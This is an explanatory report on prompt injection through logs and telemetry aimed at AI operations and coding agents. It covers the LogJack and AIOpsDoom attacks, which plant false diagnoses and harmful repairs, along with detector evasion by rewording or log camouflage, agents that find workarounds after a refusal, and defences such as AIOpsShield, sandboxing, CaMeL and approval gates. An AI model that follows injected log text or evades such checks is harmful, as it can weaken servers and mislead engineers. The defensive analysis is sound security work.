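A label stating that the text contains no instructions may not apply to the payload. AIOpsDoom's payloads contain a false cause and a repair, and a model can handle such a claim purely as data and still treat it as true. The label would have to state what the text is evidence of. For example, a coupon code is evidence of what a visitor typed, but not of which database version the shop should run.

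### How detectors work

A guardrail is a separate filter that checks a model's input or output for attacks. Many guardrails use a small model trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. This small model scores each new text, and the application blocks the text if the score is above a threshold. A lower threshold raises recall, the share of attacks that the guardrail flags, but also causes more false alarms.

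False alarms matter in logs because almost every line is harmless. If p is the share of hostile lines, r is the recall and f is the share of harmless lines that the detector flags by mistake, then

P(hostile | flagged) = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

Suppose the shop logs 100,000 lines a day, ten of them hostile, and the detector catches 90% of hostile lines and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day it would flag nine hostile lines and about 100 harmless ones. Only about 8% of its alarms would be real, so staff would probably stop reading them.

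### LogJack's guardrail test

The four guardrails that Shah tested with *LogJack* had the opposite problem and flagged almost nothing. His test software sent them the results of the agents' tool calls and recorded their verdicts but did not block anything, so the guardrails had no effect on what the agents did.

| Guardrail | Payloads detected | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield (Microsoft) | 1 of 32 | Caught an openly worded system override |
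| Model Armor (Google) | 0 of 32 | |
| ProtectAI's open-source classifier | 1 of 32 | Also flagged a harmless control |
| Bedrock's guardrail (Amazon) | Not applicable | Does not inspect tool results |

Amazon's result concerns where the guardrail sits, not how well it recognises attacks. In an internal AI feature, the employee's question is usually harmless and the danger is in the log that a tool returns. A company could switch on such a guardrail and wrongly believe that it covers the log.

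Shah reports that the guardrails detected the same payloads when he presented them without log formatting. He calls the effect "contextual camouflage". In his explanation, the classifiers learned from direct attacks, such as commands to ignore previous instructions. Timestamps, service names and error levels make the text around a payload look like routine operations, and an invented procedure number does the same for the payload itself.

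This explanation is plausible, but the formatting was probably not the only difference. The guardrails received whole tool results, with each payload surrounded by other realistic log text, so the payload may have been too small a part of the input. Shah could separate the two explanations by hiding the same payloads in ordinary prose of the same length. He also gives no counts for the test without log formatting.

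Shah reported the Model Armor result to Google's reward programme for security flaws. Google replied that guardrail bypasses in its AI products were out of scope, "regardless of how serious, creative, or easy the exploit is". The reply doesn't show whether Google intends to improve the filter, but it gives researchers less reason to look for such gaps and report them. Shah also filed a report with Microsoft.

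### Detectors against AIOpsDoom

Pasquini and colleagues tested three detectors on AIOpsDoom's payloads: Microsoft's Prompt Shields, the largest version of Meta's open Prompt-Guard 2, and DataSentinel, a research detector trained against a simulated adaptive attacker. The detectors checked each line of the telemetry and other system output separately, so a long log could not obscure a payload.

Prompt Shields and Prompt-Guard 2 caught none of the payloads, and DataSentinel caught 15%. Each line was tested on its own, so input length can't explain these failures. Koetzle and Pasquini, in *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?*, say that the payloads are too different from the attacks the detectors learned to recognise, not that the detectors are broken. A sentence that blames an error on an old software version is also hard to classify without knowing the system, because a real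 engineer could have written it.

None of the three detectors flagged a harmless line. This counts in favour of DataSentinel, but a detector would also get this result by flagging nothing at all.

A recall of 15% is far too low for a filter, although it might be enough for an alarm. In one run against the social network, AIOpsDoom left 29 records containing its text. A filter with this recall would remove about four of them and let the agent read the other 25. An alarm could need only one flagged record to stop the agent and call an engineer. If each record had an independent 15% chance of detection, the detector would have a 99% chance (1 − 0.85²⁹) of flagging at least one. In practice the chance would be lower, because a detector that misses one copy of a payload will probably miss the others.

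The company must also decide what to do with a flagged line. If the software deletes it, an intruder can hide a real attack from the analyst by putting an obvious injection in the same request. It is safer to replace only the suspicious words and leave a visible marker, as Pandey and Bhujang's keyword filter did.

Detectors can do much better in a setting they were built for. Anthropic tested its browser extension against an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. With Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, the attack success rate was 8.0% without safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones, which included better classifiers. A detector trained on logs with planted repair instructions might improve similarly, but it would still have to distinguish them from the genuine advice in many error messages.

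### Removing outside text with AIOpsShield

Pasquini and colleagues propose a defence, AIOpsShield, that makes no attempt to recognise attacks. It replaces all the text that outsiders can write, hostile or not, before the agent reads it. To do this, it first has to learn which parts of the telemetry outsiders can influence. The setup takes place before the agent goes into use:

1. AIOpsDoom's crawler lists the addresses that accept input. Staff can add any that it missed.
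2. AIOpsDoom's fuzzer sends requests to these addresses, with a unique harmless string, called a canary, in place of a payload.
3. The software searches all logs, metrics and traces for the canary, including copies with different capitals or in a common encoding.
4. For each kind of record that contains the canary, the software creates a template that separates the fixed words from the values that change. It marks the values that contained the canary as untrusted.

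Suppose this produces the following line in the shop's log:

```
20:14:09 error checkout: coupon "CANARY83" rejected for basket 5512
```

A language model turns the line into a template and gives each value a name. Simplified, the template looks like this:

```
<time> error checkout: coupon "<coupon_code, untrusted>" rejected for basket <basket_id>
```

Weeks later, a visitor types a false explanation for the shop's errors into the coupon field, followed by a harmful repair. The log stores the whole text. When the agent asks for recent errors, AIOpsShield matches the line to the template and passes on this version:

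```
21:40:52 error checkout: coupon "coupon_code#12" rejected for basket 5561
```

The agent can still see what failed, when it failed and for which basket. AIOpsShield always gives identical text the same name, so the agent can also tell whether a hundred errors came from one coupon code or from a hundred different ones. The original line stays in the log, where an engineer can read it.

The template must also fit values that look nothing like the canary. If it allowed only letters and digits, a payload with a comma in it would not match and would reach the agent unchanged. The software therefore replaces the canary with five random strings containing all kinds of printable characters, and the model must write one pattern that fits all five resulting lines. A program tests the pattern and returns any error to the model for another try. The researchers still recommend that a person check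 the templates. Records in a strict format such as JSON are easier to handle, because a program can work out their structure without a model.

### What the attack test showed

The setup produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel-booking application and 132 for the online shop. When the researchers then repeated the attacks that had succeeded in 90% of trials, none succeeded.

That result is less surprising given that the defence used the attack's own crawler and fuzzer. The templates would naturally cover the fields that AIOpsDoom could reach, and the attack did not search for gaps. The test is good evidence that replacement works where a template exists, but it cannot show how many fields the setup would miss in a company's own software.

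Pasquini and colleagues argue that the defender has the advantage because the company can read its source code and add fields by hand, while an outsider usually has to guess. This argument is reasonable for an application that rarely changes. But a new release may contain new error messages, which have no template until someone repeats the setup. Some errors also occur only in conditions that a fuzzer won't create, such as a failure at a payment provider.

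AIOpsShield changes only records that match a template, so it passes unknown kinds of records to the agent unchanged. The company could withhold those records instead, but then the agent would not see new kinds of errors, which may be the ones it most needs to investigate.

Sending requests to a website would also miss some ways into the telemetry, such as a DNS log that records invented names or a software package that prints a misleading error. Removal does little against a false Sentry report, because someone with the DSN can write every part of it. Replacing all the text an outsider could have written would leave the coding agent with an empty report. The researchers acknowledge that AIOpsShield can't protect an agent if an attacker can poison its tools or its other sources of input.

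### The effect on normal diagnosis

Removing text could make an agent worse at its job. To check, the researchers ran a Flash agent with GPT-4.1 on 12 diagnosis and repair tasks that involved no attack. The agent attempted each task three times with AIOpsShield and three times without it. It succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with the defence and 18 of 36 without it.

The difference of one run could easily be chance, but the test was unlikely to find a problem. The only faults in the tasks were a service set to the wrong network port and a user account missing from a database. Both are faults in the company's own setup, which an engineer could diagnose without knowing what any customer had typed. In five of the 12 tasks, the agent failed every time even without AIOpsShield, so the defence could not have made the result worse.

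Koetzle and Pasquini say the approach works because an application produces a limited set of records with a predictable structure, and because the agent does not need the outsiders' text for its task. The experiment tested the last point and supports it for faults of this kind.

### When an engineer needs the removed text

Other faults depend on exactly what the customer typed. Suppose the shop's search fails on any name with an apostrophe. After replacement, the agent sees that `search_text#7` and `search_text#31` caused errors and that other searches worked. It can't see that both contain an apostrophe, which an engineer reading the original log would notice at once.

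Free-text error messages are even harder to handle. A supplier's system may return a sentence explaining why it refused an order, which the shop's software then copies into its log. Part of that sentence may come from the customer. If AIOpsShield replaces the whole sentence, the agent loses the explanation, but if it leaves the sentence unchanged, the agent may read text that an outsider wrote.

Replacing outsiders' text would remove much of the evidence a security operations centre needs, such as the requested URL that reveals an SQL injection. In a support ticket, nearly all the useful text comes from the customer. Pasquini and colleagues describe the same limit for applications that answer questions about web pages, which need the untrusted text to produce an answer.

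A company could replace the text with a description instead of a bare name. An ordinary program, without a language model, could report that a search term had seven characters and contained an apostrophe, or that a coupon code was 140 characters long when it should be eight. This would be enough to diagnose many input errors, and an outsider could not use it to pass a sentence to the agent. If the agent needed more, it could ask an engineer to look at the original line. It is still unclear whether agents would diagnose such faults well from descriptions alone.

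### Models trained to resist injections

When the outsider's text has to stay in the prompt, protection depends largely on the model. OpenAI trains its models against an attacker model called GPT-Red, an approach also used in the *IH-Challenge* study. GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which a model improves by competing with other models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September 2026, resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in OpenAI's own automated test, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about one-eighteenth of what it was. OpenAI has dropped two older injection tests because recent models score too well on them.

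The security company Gray Swan tests models with attacks from its public competitions, in which people try to make agents steal data, destroy it or send money. On 1,810 of these attacks, the estimated attack success rate within 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5% for Astra with its safeguards and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic has published lower rates for its own models. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes these results, also from a Gray Swan test:

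| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Sol's rate is 20.0% here and 27.0% in OpenAI's report, so the two companies must have used different attacks, settings or versions of the model. This makes it hard to compare Astra's 8.5% with Opus 5's 2.0%. The gap is wide enough that Opus 5 may well be more resistant, but the figures don't show by how much.

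Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) states that it matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the document. The card also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

Opus 5 did even better in a test of browser agents, where no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But Anthropic claims the model is nearly immune only in Anthropic's own software, so a company that builds Opus 5 into its log tools can't assume the same result.

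### Why the tests disagree

The results for the three versions of GPT-5.6 depend heavily on the attacks used. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own test of indirect injection, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Luna was slightly more robust than the other two in that test, but it was by far the least robust in the Gray Swan results that Anthropic published.

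This may be because OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train its models and to test them. A model may learn how GPT-Red tends to attack without becoming equally good at resisting people. Astra's results fit this explanation. At a failure rate of 0.21% per attempt, 15 attempts at each scenario could succeed in at most about 3% of scenarios, compared with Gray Swan's figure of 8.5%. The scenarios also differ, though, and some of Gray Swan's may be harder.

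A model's resistance to injection also depends on the type of task. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model controlled a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. The same model also ran some of *LogJack*'s planted commands, so a company that had seen only the coding result could have underestimated the risk.

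Developers also choose which tests to publish. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that they covered different tests and uses, so a buyer can't simply rank the models by their published rates. Running *LogJack* and AIOpsDoom on the newest models would be more relevant to a feature that reads logs, but nobody seems to have published such results for Opus 5.5 or Astra.

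### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Most of these tests use a fixed set of attacks. If sᵢ is the chance that attack i works on a given model, a test with m attacks measures the average:

average success = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ) / m

An attacker who can practise does not send an average payload. They look for the one with the highest sᵢ and send that.

Suppose a model always resists 998 payloads out of 1,000 and always follows the other two. Testing all 1,000 gives an attack success rate of 0.2%. An attacker with access to the same model who tries the payloads in random order will find one that works after about 334 tries on average. Reusing that payload then succeeds every time, at least until the developer changes the model. The attacker can also rewrite a payload after each failure to try attacks that were never in the test.

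This is why the paid attackers in OpenAI's earlier study still succeeded against a model that had scored 100% on a fixed set of injections. Shah cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past all eight defences tested.

Gray Swan's test of Astra is tougher than most because it allows 15 attempts, but it still uses a fixed set of attacks. They came from competitions held in the first months of 2026, before Astra's release, so the participants were attacking other models. The 8.5% measures how well those attacks work on Astra. An attacker who worked on Astra itself would probably succeed more often.

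More attempts help an attacker even without much adaptation. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last figure would have been 99%, so the model probably resisted some of the attacks consistently.

Detectors have the same weakness, because anyone can download Prompt-Guard 2 or ProtectAI's classifier and reword a payload until the detector no longer flags it. The attacker can do this without contacting the company, so the lack of feedback from an internal AI feature offers no protection at this stage. The payload must also get the model to follow it, and avoiding every suspicious phrase may make that less likely. AIOpsDoom's payloads evaded the detectors and still worked on the model, without any tuning against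 the detectors.

When a template matches, AIOpsShield replaces the text regardless of what it says, so rewording an attack doesn't help. An attacker would have to find a field without a template or a value that the template fails to match. The company can search its own software for these gaps first, using the source code.

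## Limiting what the feature can reach and do

Every defence described so far lets some payloads through. A company can also limit what the model can read, change or send, which reduces the harm when the model follows a payload. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so rewording a payload doesn't weaken them.

### Whose permissions should apply

David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. For example, a visitor to the web shop may submit a coupon code but may not open tickets for the developers, so a model that has read the visitor's coupon code may not open them either.

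Taken literally, the rule would also forbid the morning summary, because the model needs all customers' errors and the visitor is not allowed to read other customers' errors. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes a less restrictive principle. Once an agent has read untrusted data, it must be impossible for that data to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings. The agent may still produce text, but the text must not leak data or manipulate another agent that reads it later.

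David C suggests judging the stakes by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the model's tools. If the shop would never let anonymous visitors create developer tickets, the model that reads their coupon codes shouldn't be able to create them either.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that stealing data requires all three parts of the trifecta, so removing any one stops the theft. The table lists the parts and applies this to the shop's dashboard.

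| Part removed | How the shop could do it | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Show the model only error types and counts, without customer details or tokens | Falsify the summary or cause a harmful ticket |
| Untrusted content | Replace all text that visitors wrote | Nothing through the covered fields |
| A way out | Show answers as plain text, block outgoing requests and keep tickets away from customers | Falsify the summary or cause a harmful ticket |

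Only the second change addresses the injection itself. The other two prevent data theft but leave the model open to manipulation. AIOpsDoom's false repairs work without private data or a way to send data out, because the attacker benefits as soon as someone installs the vulnerable database. A company that uses the trifecta as its only test could therefore approve an agent that can't leak data but can still weaken a server.

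Willison notes that vendors usually fix these flaws by blocking the route by which data leaves, as Google did when it stopped showing clickable links in Gemini's log summaries. This works while one vendor controls the whole product. With MCP, a developer can connect an error tracker, a private code store and a web tool from three different vendors, creating the trifecta in a combination that no vendor has tested. GitHub's MCP server could create the trifecta by itself, because it could read public issues that anyone can write, open private code and propose a public change containing that code.

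### Read-only tools and short-lived credentials

The shop can start by giving the summary feature an account that can read errors and do nothing else. It can also restrict which errors the account reads, for example to those from one service in the past day. In the Supabase demonstration, an agent limited to the support worker's account could not have leaked the data.

A tool described as "read-only" may be able to do more than read. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of `find`, a standard command that searches for files but can also run a program on each file it finds. They recommend giving the agent a purpose-built search tool instead. Similarly, a tool that fetches web pages can send data out in any request it makes.

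Agents that repair systems need some power to make changes. Bilal and colleagues separate the power to propose a change from the power to apply it. For example, an agent could write a complete configuration change, and a different program with its own account would decide whether to install it.

Credentials need limits too. If the feature's access token expires after 15 minutes, a thief who receives it the next morning can't use it, but it can still be misused before it expires. Keeping the credential away from the agent altogether is safer. The agent sends its request without the credential, and a separate program checks the request, adds the credential and forwards it. A payload could still misuse the service through the agent, but neither the agent nor a program it starts could copy the credential.

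### Sandboxes and limits on traffic

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which a program can reach only certain files and network addresses. It matters most for coding agents, which otherwise run with all of the developer's permissions. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists three controls that its AI security team considers mandatory:

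- Block network connections except to known destinations, so that a hostile program can't send data out or give an attacker remote control.
- Block writing outside the project's folder. Some files elsewhere, such as the settings that a command line loads at start-up, run automatically.
- Block all changes to the agent's own configuration, even inside the project's folder and even if the user approves. These files can contain commands that run outside the sandbox, or instructions that steer every later session.

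NVIDIA recommends having the operating system enforce these limits. A filter inside the agent checks only the command the agent tries to run. If that command starts a script and the script starts another program, the filter has no control over that program, but the operating system's limits apply to all three.

NVIDIA also recommends blocking access to files outside the project, keeping keys away from the agent and running the sandbox on a virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. It advises clearing or replacing the sandbox regularly so that code and secrets don't accumulate in it. Each time an action would break a limit, a person should approve it, because an attacker could reuse a single approval that covered all later cases.

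These controls would reduce the harm from a hostile package like the one in Tenet's attack. The shop's coding agent might still read the false Sentry report and install the package, but the package would run in a sandbox with no cloud keys to steal and no connection to the attacker's server.

It could still change the shop's source code, since the agent has to write there to do its job. If a developer accepted that change, the hostile code would leave the sandbox in the next release. The project's folder may also contain its own keys, often in a settings file. The list of permitted destinations has to include places the developer needs, such as a public code library or a code-hosting service, where an attacker may have an account that can receive data. Even looking up a network name can send data out, because the name can contain the data, so NVIDIA recommends limiting these lookups to trusted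 servers.

NVIDIA's guidance explicitly excludes inaccurate or manipulated answers, which it treats as the user's responsibility. A sandbox therefore does not protect a developer who believes a false diagnosis.

### Checking each proposed action

An ordinary program can also check every tool call before it takes effect. The model proposes a call, and the program compares it with fixed rules and either runs or rejects it. An operations agent at the shop might have these rules:

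- Install database versions only from a list that the security team maintains.
- Never add a new source of software.
- Never turn off encryption.
- Try each change on one server first, and undo it if errors increase.

The first three would block the three harmful repairs in the AIOpsDoom experiments, no matter how convincing the explanation was. The fourth would catch some honest mistakes, but not a downgrade to a version that works well but has a security flaw.

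Bilal and colleagues want such checks to become stricter as an agent gains more authority. They also limit how many actions the agent may take and require records that let an auditor reconstruct its decisions. Much of the evidence for these checks comes from network engineering that predates language models. It shows that a program can verify a network change, but it is less informative about how well an agent works when such a program keeps rejecting its proposals.

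*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, points out that an agent may also look for another way to finish the task after a refusal. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that if a rule stops a hijacked coding agent from installing a package, the agent could instead add a line to the source code that requires the package. The developer would then see an error about the missing package and might install it by hand.

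The rules also have to permit some actions that are only sometimes appropriate, such as restarting a server, which is sensible when a fault is real but harmful when it was invented. To tell these cases apart, the program would need to determine whether an outsider's text led to the proposed action.

### Fixing the plan before reading the data

One design prevents outsiders' text from influencing which tools the agent uses. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call it "plan-then-execute". At the shop it would go like this:

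1. An employee asks for a summary of last night's checkout errors, to be sent to the engineer on duty.
2. The model sees only this request and a description of the available tools. It writes a plan with three steps: read the errors, summarise them and send the summary to the engineer.
3. The application fixes the plan.
4. The application reads the errors, and the model writes the summary.
5. The application sends the summary and rejects any call that isn't in the plan.

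A coupon code that contains an instruction to open a ticket can no longer make the feature open one, because the plan has no step for opening tickets. The payload can still change the summary, since the model reads it in step 4.

The protection also depends on how much each planned tool can do. If the plan permits commands for finding and moving files, a payload could influence which files the agent finds and where it moves them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an injection that uses two such harmless-looking commands to copy private files to a public folder.

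### Tracking where each value came from

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, also controls the values that go into each tool call. It builds on the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, a privileged model plans the task and can use tools but never sees untrusted data, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools.

Dividing the work between a privileged model and a quarantined one does not stop every attack. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives an example from the DeepMind paper in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in some meeting notes. If an attacker has added text to the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address. The privileged model's plan, though correct, then sends the document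 there.

CaMeL closes this gap by recording where each value came from. Suppose an employee at the shop asks the assistant to send a summary of the checkout errors to whoever is responsible for the checkout. The privileged model writes a short program, simplified here:

```
errors  = read_errors(service="checkout", period="last night")
owner   = quarantined_model("Who is responsible?", errors)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these errors", errors)
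send_message(to=owner, text=summary)
```

A special interpreter runs the program line by line. It marks `errors` as untrusted because visitors can write to the log, and it marks `owner` and `summary` as untrusted because both come from `errors`. Before running the last line, the interpreter checks the shop's policy, which might require the recipient to come from a trusted source. `owner` does not, so the interpreter stops the message or asks the employee to confirm the address. If the program had looked up the owner in the staff directory, the message would have gone out.

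The policy in this example allows untrusted text in the body of a message, because otherwise nobody could send a summary. The engineer may therefore still receive a false summary.

Microsoft researchers built a related system called FIDES. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe labels that record who could have written a piece of data and who may read it. If a program combines two pieces, x and y, the labels combine like this:

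writers(x and y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

When two pieces of data are combined, anyone who could write either piece could have influenced the result, and only people who may read both may read the result. Any visitor could therefore have influenced a summary of all the shop's errors, but only staff may read it. A simple policy would block any important action based on data an outsider could have written, and any message to someone who may not read the data.

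FIDES can also let a small, controlled amount of untrusted data reach the planning model. The quarantined model picks an answer from a fixed list, and the planning model receives only that answer. If the shop has eight categories of error, an attacker can influence at most three bits, which is enough to put an error in the wrong category but not to pass on an instruction.

### When one agent passes work to another

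These guarantees can fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which one agent read a database, another sent messages and a third assigned tasks to both. Each agent ran its own copy of CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, and the database contained a hidden instruction to email the applicants' data to an outsider.

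The coordinating agent and the agent that read the database both kept to their plans. But the coordinating agent included the summary, which still contained the hidden instruction, in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it planned an additional email to the attacker.

The researchers' solution sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the labels attached to the data. On a benchmark with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate copy in each agent and 0.0% with the new method. Despite the 0.2% figure, separate copies leave a gap that an attacker who knows about it can use, as the Slack test shows.

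Sentry's repair agent, Seer, passes its diagnosis to a coding agent in much the same way. If the coding agent receives that diagnosis as an instruction, using CaMeL inside the coding agent would not help, because CaMeL would treat the false fix as trusted.

### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks that an attacker can try to disrupt. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o completed without an attack. The last column gives the percentage of tasks in which the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads along the way.

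| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks | Steps depend on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Averaged over the four settings, task completion fell from about 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES with its checks on, but successful injections also fell, from 152 to zero by the researchers' count. The zero is partly due to the set-up, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted whenever one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company has to decide which fields to mark without a list of the attacks.

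GPT-4o dates from 2024, and better models use these designs more successfully. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that their method tended to reduce performance less as models became more capable, and only modestly for the strongest ones.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which tested several defences on newly written attack cases, reports a less favourable result for CaMeL. CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate, at 2.5%, compared with 17.5% without a defence. But only 27.5% of tasks were completed with CaMeL, compared with 90% with one filter, which let through 7.5% of attacks. The percentages are consistent with about 40 cases, so CaMeL may have stopped only two more attacks than the filter. The attacks were also not tailored to the filter,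 and attackers who can practise against a filter usually succeed more often.

### Why debugging fits these designs badly

Someone looking for an unknown fault uses each result to decide what to check next. In one AIOpsDoom trial, the agent opened the web server's logs only in its fifth query. It could not have planned its queries in advance, because a different memory reading might have led it to check something else.

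Costa and colleagues call such tasks data dependent, meaning that no single sequence of actions works for all the data the agent might find. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the checks blocked by design. A coding agent that carries out the fix suggested in an error report is also following instructions in the data it reads.

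Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar loss for agents that query databases. If the model never receives the results, it can't check whether they answer the question or whether another query is needed. Their safest design for a coding agent converts outside documentation into a strict list of functions, for example with names of at most 30 characters. The conversion would probably remove a payload, but it would also remove the explanations and examples that programmers rely on.

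A plan can include branches for familiar faults. For example, the shop could prepare a plan that checks whether the payment provider is responding, then whether the database is full, and chooses a prepared repair for each case. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the approach to agents that operate a computer and found that fixed plans with such checks work for many tasks that seem to need constant observation. Dependence on the data was still the main limit.

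None of these experiments tested diagnosing software faults from logs. Task performance could easily drop more there than in AgentDojo's office tasks, 95% of which have a sequence of steps the agent can plan in advance.

### What human approval adds

A company can reduce this drawback by letting the agent investigate freely but requiring a person to approve every change. This prevents changes nobody knows about and gives the reviewer time to ask a colleague or open the original log entry.

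However, people don't examine every request carefully. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated agent. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve each action separately allowed 40.3% of the excessive ones.

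Another group, who first wrote general rules with the options "allow", "ask" and "never", let through about 60%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the system sent most decisions back to them, and they usually approved. A model that automatically reviewed the actions let through about 46%.

In Yan's study, the agent itself produced the excessive actions, and they were not disguised as repairs. An engineer would understand a technical request better than the study's participants did, but an attacker would also work harder to make the request look reasonable, as AIOpsDoom does with its false repairs. The study therefore doesn't measure how well engineers would review repairs, but it does show that people can miss many excessive actions.

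Habit makes the problem worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that users may keep approving requests because they are tired or want to keep working, not necessarily because they trust the agent more. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request told them too little. For example, a request to run a set-up script or install a package looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script or package contains.

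Some products now ask people for approval less often. According to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Anthropic has made auto mode the default for Claude Code on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, Claude Code decides on many permissions without asking. This reduces approval fatigue, but the decisions then rest partly on another model, which may also misjudge hostile text.

Approval probably works best when reserved for a few important actions, with a screen that shows what the action will change, whether it can be undone and whether an outsider's text contributed to it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes showing the combined effect of the agent's actions so far, because each step can look harmless on its own. Some actions should have no approval button. NVIDIA recommends company-wide bans that individual users can't override, so a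 tired developer can't carelessly approve a banned action.

### The shop's dashboard, redesigned

The shop's original dashboard gave the model every error of the previous day and let it open tickets. Under the rules above, it could work like this:

1. An ordinary program collects the errors and counts them by type. It removes access tokens and customer details, and replaces visitors' text with short descriptions, such as "coupon code, 140 characters, expected eight".
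2. The model receives the result and has no tools. The program that fetched the errors used a read-only credential, which expires after 15 minutes and never enters the prompt.
3. For each type of error, the model returns a category from a fixed list and a short explanation.
4. The program checks that every error in the answer exists. It adds the counts itself and displays the explanation as plain text, next to a link to the original entry.
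5. The employee decides whether to open a ticket. The ticket keeps the program's facts apart from the model's explanation and labels the explanation as unverified.
6. The server that runs the feature can connect only to the log store, the ticket system and the model's provider.
7. The shop keeps the prompt and the answer, so that it can later trace a bad ticket to the text that caused it.

These limits make the attack harder for the person testing stolen payment cards. Even if a payload gets the model to describe the night as ordinary, the dashboard still shows several hundred failed payments, because the model doesn't control the counts. A payload also can't open a ticket, load an image or reach another customer's token.

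Injected text can still affect the explanation if it arrives through a field that the program doesn't recognise as containing a visitor's text. Suppose the program covers 95% of the fields that reach the log and an attacker picks one at random. With the other invented values from the earlier calculation, the chance of success per attempt falls from 2.25% to about 0.11%. An attacker who finds an uncovered field and keeps using it still has a 2.25% chance on each attempt, but can only make the explanation misleading.

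A developer might still believe that explanation and install an old database version, or paste the ticket into a coding agent that treats it as an instruction from staff. The shop therefore also needs the sandbox and the list of permitted versions, even though they belong to different systems from the dashboard.

The redesign also makes the feature less useful. Employees have to open tickets themselves, and the model may miss faults that depend on what a customer typed. A small shop might reasonably decide that a table of error counts, with no language model, is good enough.

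### Who should fix the problem

A single attack can pass through a log service, a connector, an agent and a model that a company has combined. The company and the provider of each part can all point to someone else who could have stopped the attack.

The log service has the strongest reason for not stopping these attacks itself, because it can't verify reports from the public. Sentry made this argument when it declined to fix the root cause of Tenet's attack. The connector can do more because it can still label outside text, and nobody later in the chain can reliably restore a missing label. The agent's maker then has to preserve that label when one agent passes work to another.

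The agent's maker also chooses the default settings, and most of NVIDIA's controls are technical measures that a coding agent could have on by default. The list of permitted destinations is an exception, because each company knows its own needs and a strict default would interrupt legitimate work. Those objections hardly apply to the ban on agents changing their own configuration.

Model developers can make successful injections rarer, and their recent results show that this is worth doing. But David C thinks the risk cannot be removed from current models. He advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and to prefer vendors who can explain how their product reduces the risk.

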